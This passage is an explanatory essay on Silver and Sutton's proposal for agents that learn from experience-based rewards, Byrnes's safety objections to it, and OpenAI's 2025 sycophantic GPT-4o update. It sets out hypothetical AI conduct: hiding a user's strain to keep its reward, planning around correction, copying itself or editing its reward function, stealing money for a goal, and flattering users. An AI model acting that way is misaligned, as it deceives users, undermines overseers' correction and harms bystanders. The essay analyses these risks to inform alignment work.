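Silver and Sutton had already addressed part of this criticism in their original proposal. They expect the agent's reward function to change over time. If an agent were making too many paperclips, for example, people would show concern, and the system would change the reward long before the agent had used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise them when someone exploits them. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment, and that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

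Byrnes accepts that correction works well today. If the CoastRunners boat goes in circles, its designers can turn it off, change the reward and train it again. But he objects that a sufficiently capable agent will plan for this, just as someone packs a lunch when they expect the cafeteria to be closed.

Suppose a fitness agent earns 10 points a day by pushing its user too hard. If the user complains after 10 days, the developers will change the reward, and the agent's new behavior will score only 2 points a day under the original reward. Over 100 days, the agent would get 10 × 10 + 90 × 2 = 280 points. If it can hide the strain from the user, and doing so lowers its score by 1 point a day, it would get 9 × 100 = 900 points. An agent that judges its plans by its current reward therefore has a reason to prevent the complaint.

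That calculation assumes that the agent cares about the lower level, the weighted sum of measurements. Silver and Sutton also mention a reading of their scheme in which the user's feedback is the agent's overall objective and the measurements are only a means to it. This agent would welcome new weights if they made the user happier, but it would also have a reason to control the feedback. Developers would need an agent that accepts correction without trying to influence the people who correct it, and the scheme doesn't produce one under either reading.

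Another objection is that some plans can't be undone. The agent's value function can rate such a plan wrongly, and the reward corrects that rating only after the agent has acted. Byrnes argues that this is too late if the agent has already copied itself to another computer or edited its reward function.

One remedy would be to give the agent only short-term goals, such as improving the user's fitness over the next hour. The agent would then have little reason to hide anything for months. But Byrnes points out that it would also lose the ability to pursue long-term goals, which is one of the main attractions of Silver and Sutton's proposal. Silver and Sutton offer a different safeguard. They note that learning from the physical world takes time, since a new drug, for example, still needs trials. This could slow the development of more capable agents, but it wouldn't delay an agent that already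 knows enough to deceive its user.

Correction also depends on the right people noticing a problem. A user who passes the Spanish exam may be delighted and never learn that the agent stole the money for the tutors. The victims of the theft aren't users of that agent, so their distress might never affect its reward.

### When users liked the wrong model

OpenAI had a small-scale problem with user satisfaction in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

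OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the weight given to each affects the result. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user ratings give them 5 and 9. If ratings make up 20 percent of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. At 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. The ratings could still be useful for spotting bad answers, but giving them a weight above one third would train the model to flatter.

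Before the update's release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI went with the positive results over the testers' impressions and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

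OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The case is good evidence that satisfaction can fail as a reward, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with the same model trained without the ratings.

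Silver and Sutton could also object that a thumbs-up is a poor version of what they propose, because a user who rates advice right after reading it hasn't yet seen what happens when they follow it. OpenAI's first post on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), similarly blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help when bad advice leads to regret, but it would help less if flattery also made people satisfied in the long run, or if they never connected a bad outcome with the advice.

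The quick reversal supports Silver and Sutton's view that people can correct a reward by trial and error. But it doesn't count against Byrnes, who expects correction to keep working until agents can plan around it. OpenAI had the old model ready, and there is no sign that the new one tried to stop the reversal. People also had to look beyond the signals that had made the update seem successful. If user satisfaction were the top-level objective, developers would need other evidence to detect when satisfied users were getting worse advice.

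### What Silver's and Sutton's companies have said

Both researchers now run companies that aim to build agents that learn from experience. Neither company appears to have said specifically where its agents' rewards will come from.

Silver left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. In September, Kahn (2026) reported its new hires in the Fortune article *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. The company confirmed the hires but declined to comment further. Kahn explains that in reinforcement learning the person who trains the model sets the reward, but this describes the method in general, not Ineffable's plans.

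Huang and Lin, writing for Ineffable's investor Sequoia in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, say the company aims to build a system that will discover all knowledge through its own experience, with no pre-training. This makes the source of reward more important, because an agent that starts without human text won't initially know what "improve my fitness" means. If Ineffable wanted to use the scheme from 2025, a separate network that already understood language might have to turn the request into a reward. The company hasn't said whether it plans to do so.

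Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed announced Oak Lab in July 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that they want to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts of power. The Decoder reports in *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab* that Sutton wants such agents to handle variation, evaluation and selection on their own. "Evaluation" could mean that the agent judges its own ideas by a reward it has been given, or that it produces the reward itself.

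His NeurIPS talk *The Oak Architecture* summarizes his earlier work on Oak, a design for an agent that sets its own smaller goals. The agent picks out a feature of its experience and sets itself the task of bringing that feature about. It then learns how to do the task, learns to predict the result and uses the prediction in its plans. For instance, a robot might notice that doors can be open or closed and practice opening them. The agent gains useful skills this way, but the summary doesn't specify the main reward that would determine when to use them.

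Sutton came closest to naming a source of reward in a July 2026 interview, *对话强化学习之父萨顿* ("A conversation with Sutton, the father of reinforcement learning"), which Jin Yezi published for the Chinese news outlet Yicai. He described how babies play with one thing until they stop learning from it, then get bored and move on. He suggested that an agent could measure its own learning progress and turn that into an internal reward. He presented this as a promising idea and didn't say that Oak Lab had settled on it.

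Researchers could measure an agent's progress by how much its prediction errors fall. If its error in predicting how a toy moves drops from 0.5 to 0.3, it earns a reward of 0.2. Once it had learned all it could about random static on a television, it would earn nothing for watching more, because the remaining error would never fall. Such a reward needs no expert ratings and no choice between steps and sleep, and it could produce an agent with many skills. But a robot that learned only from this reward would have no reason to keep a floor clean. It might practice cleaning while it was improving, then leave the floor dirty and look for something new to learn.
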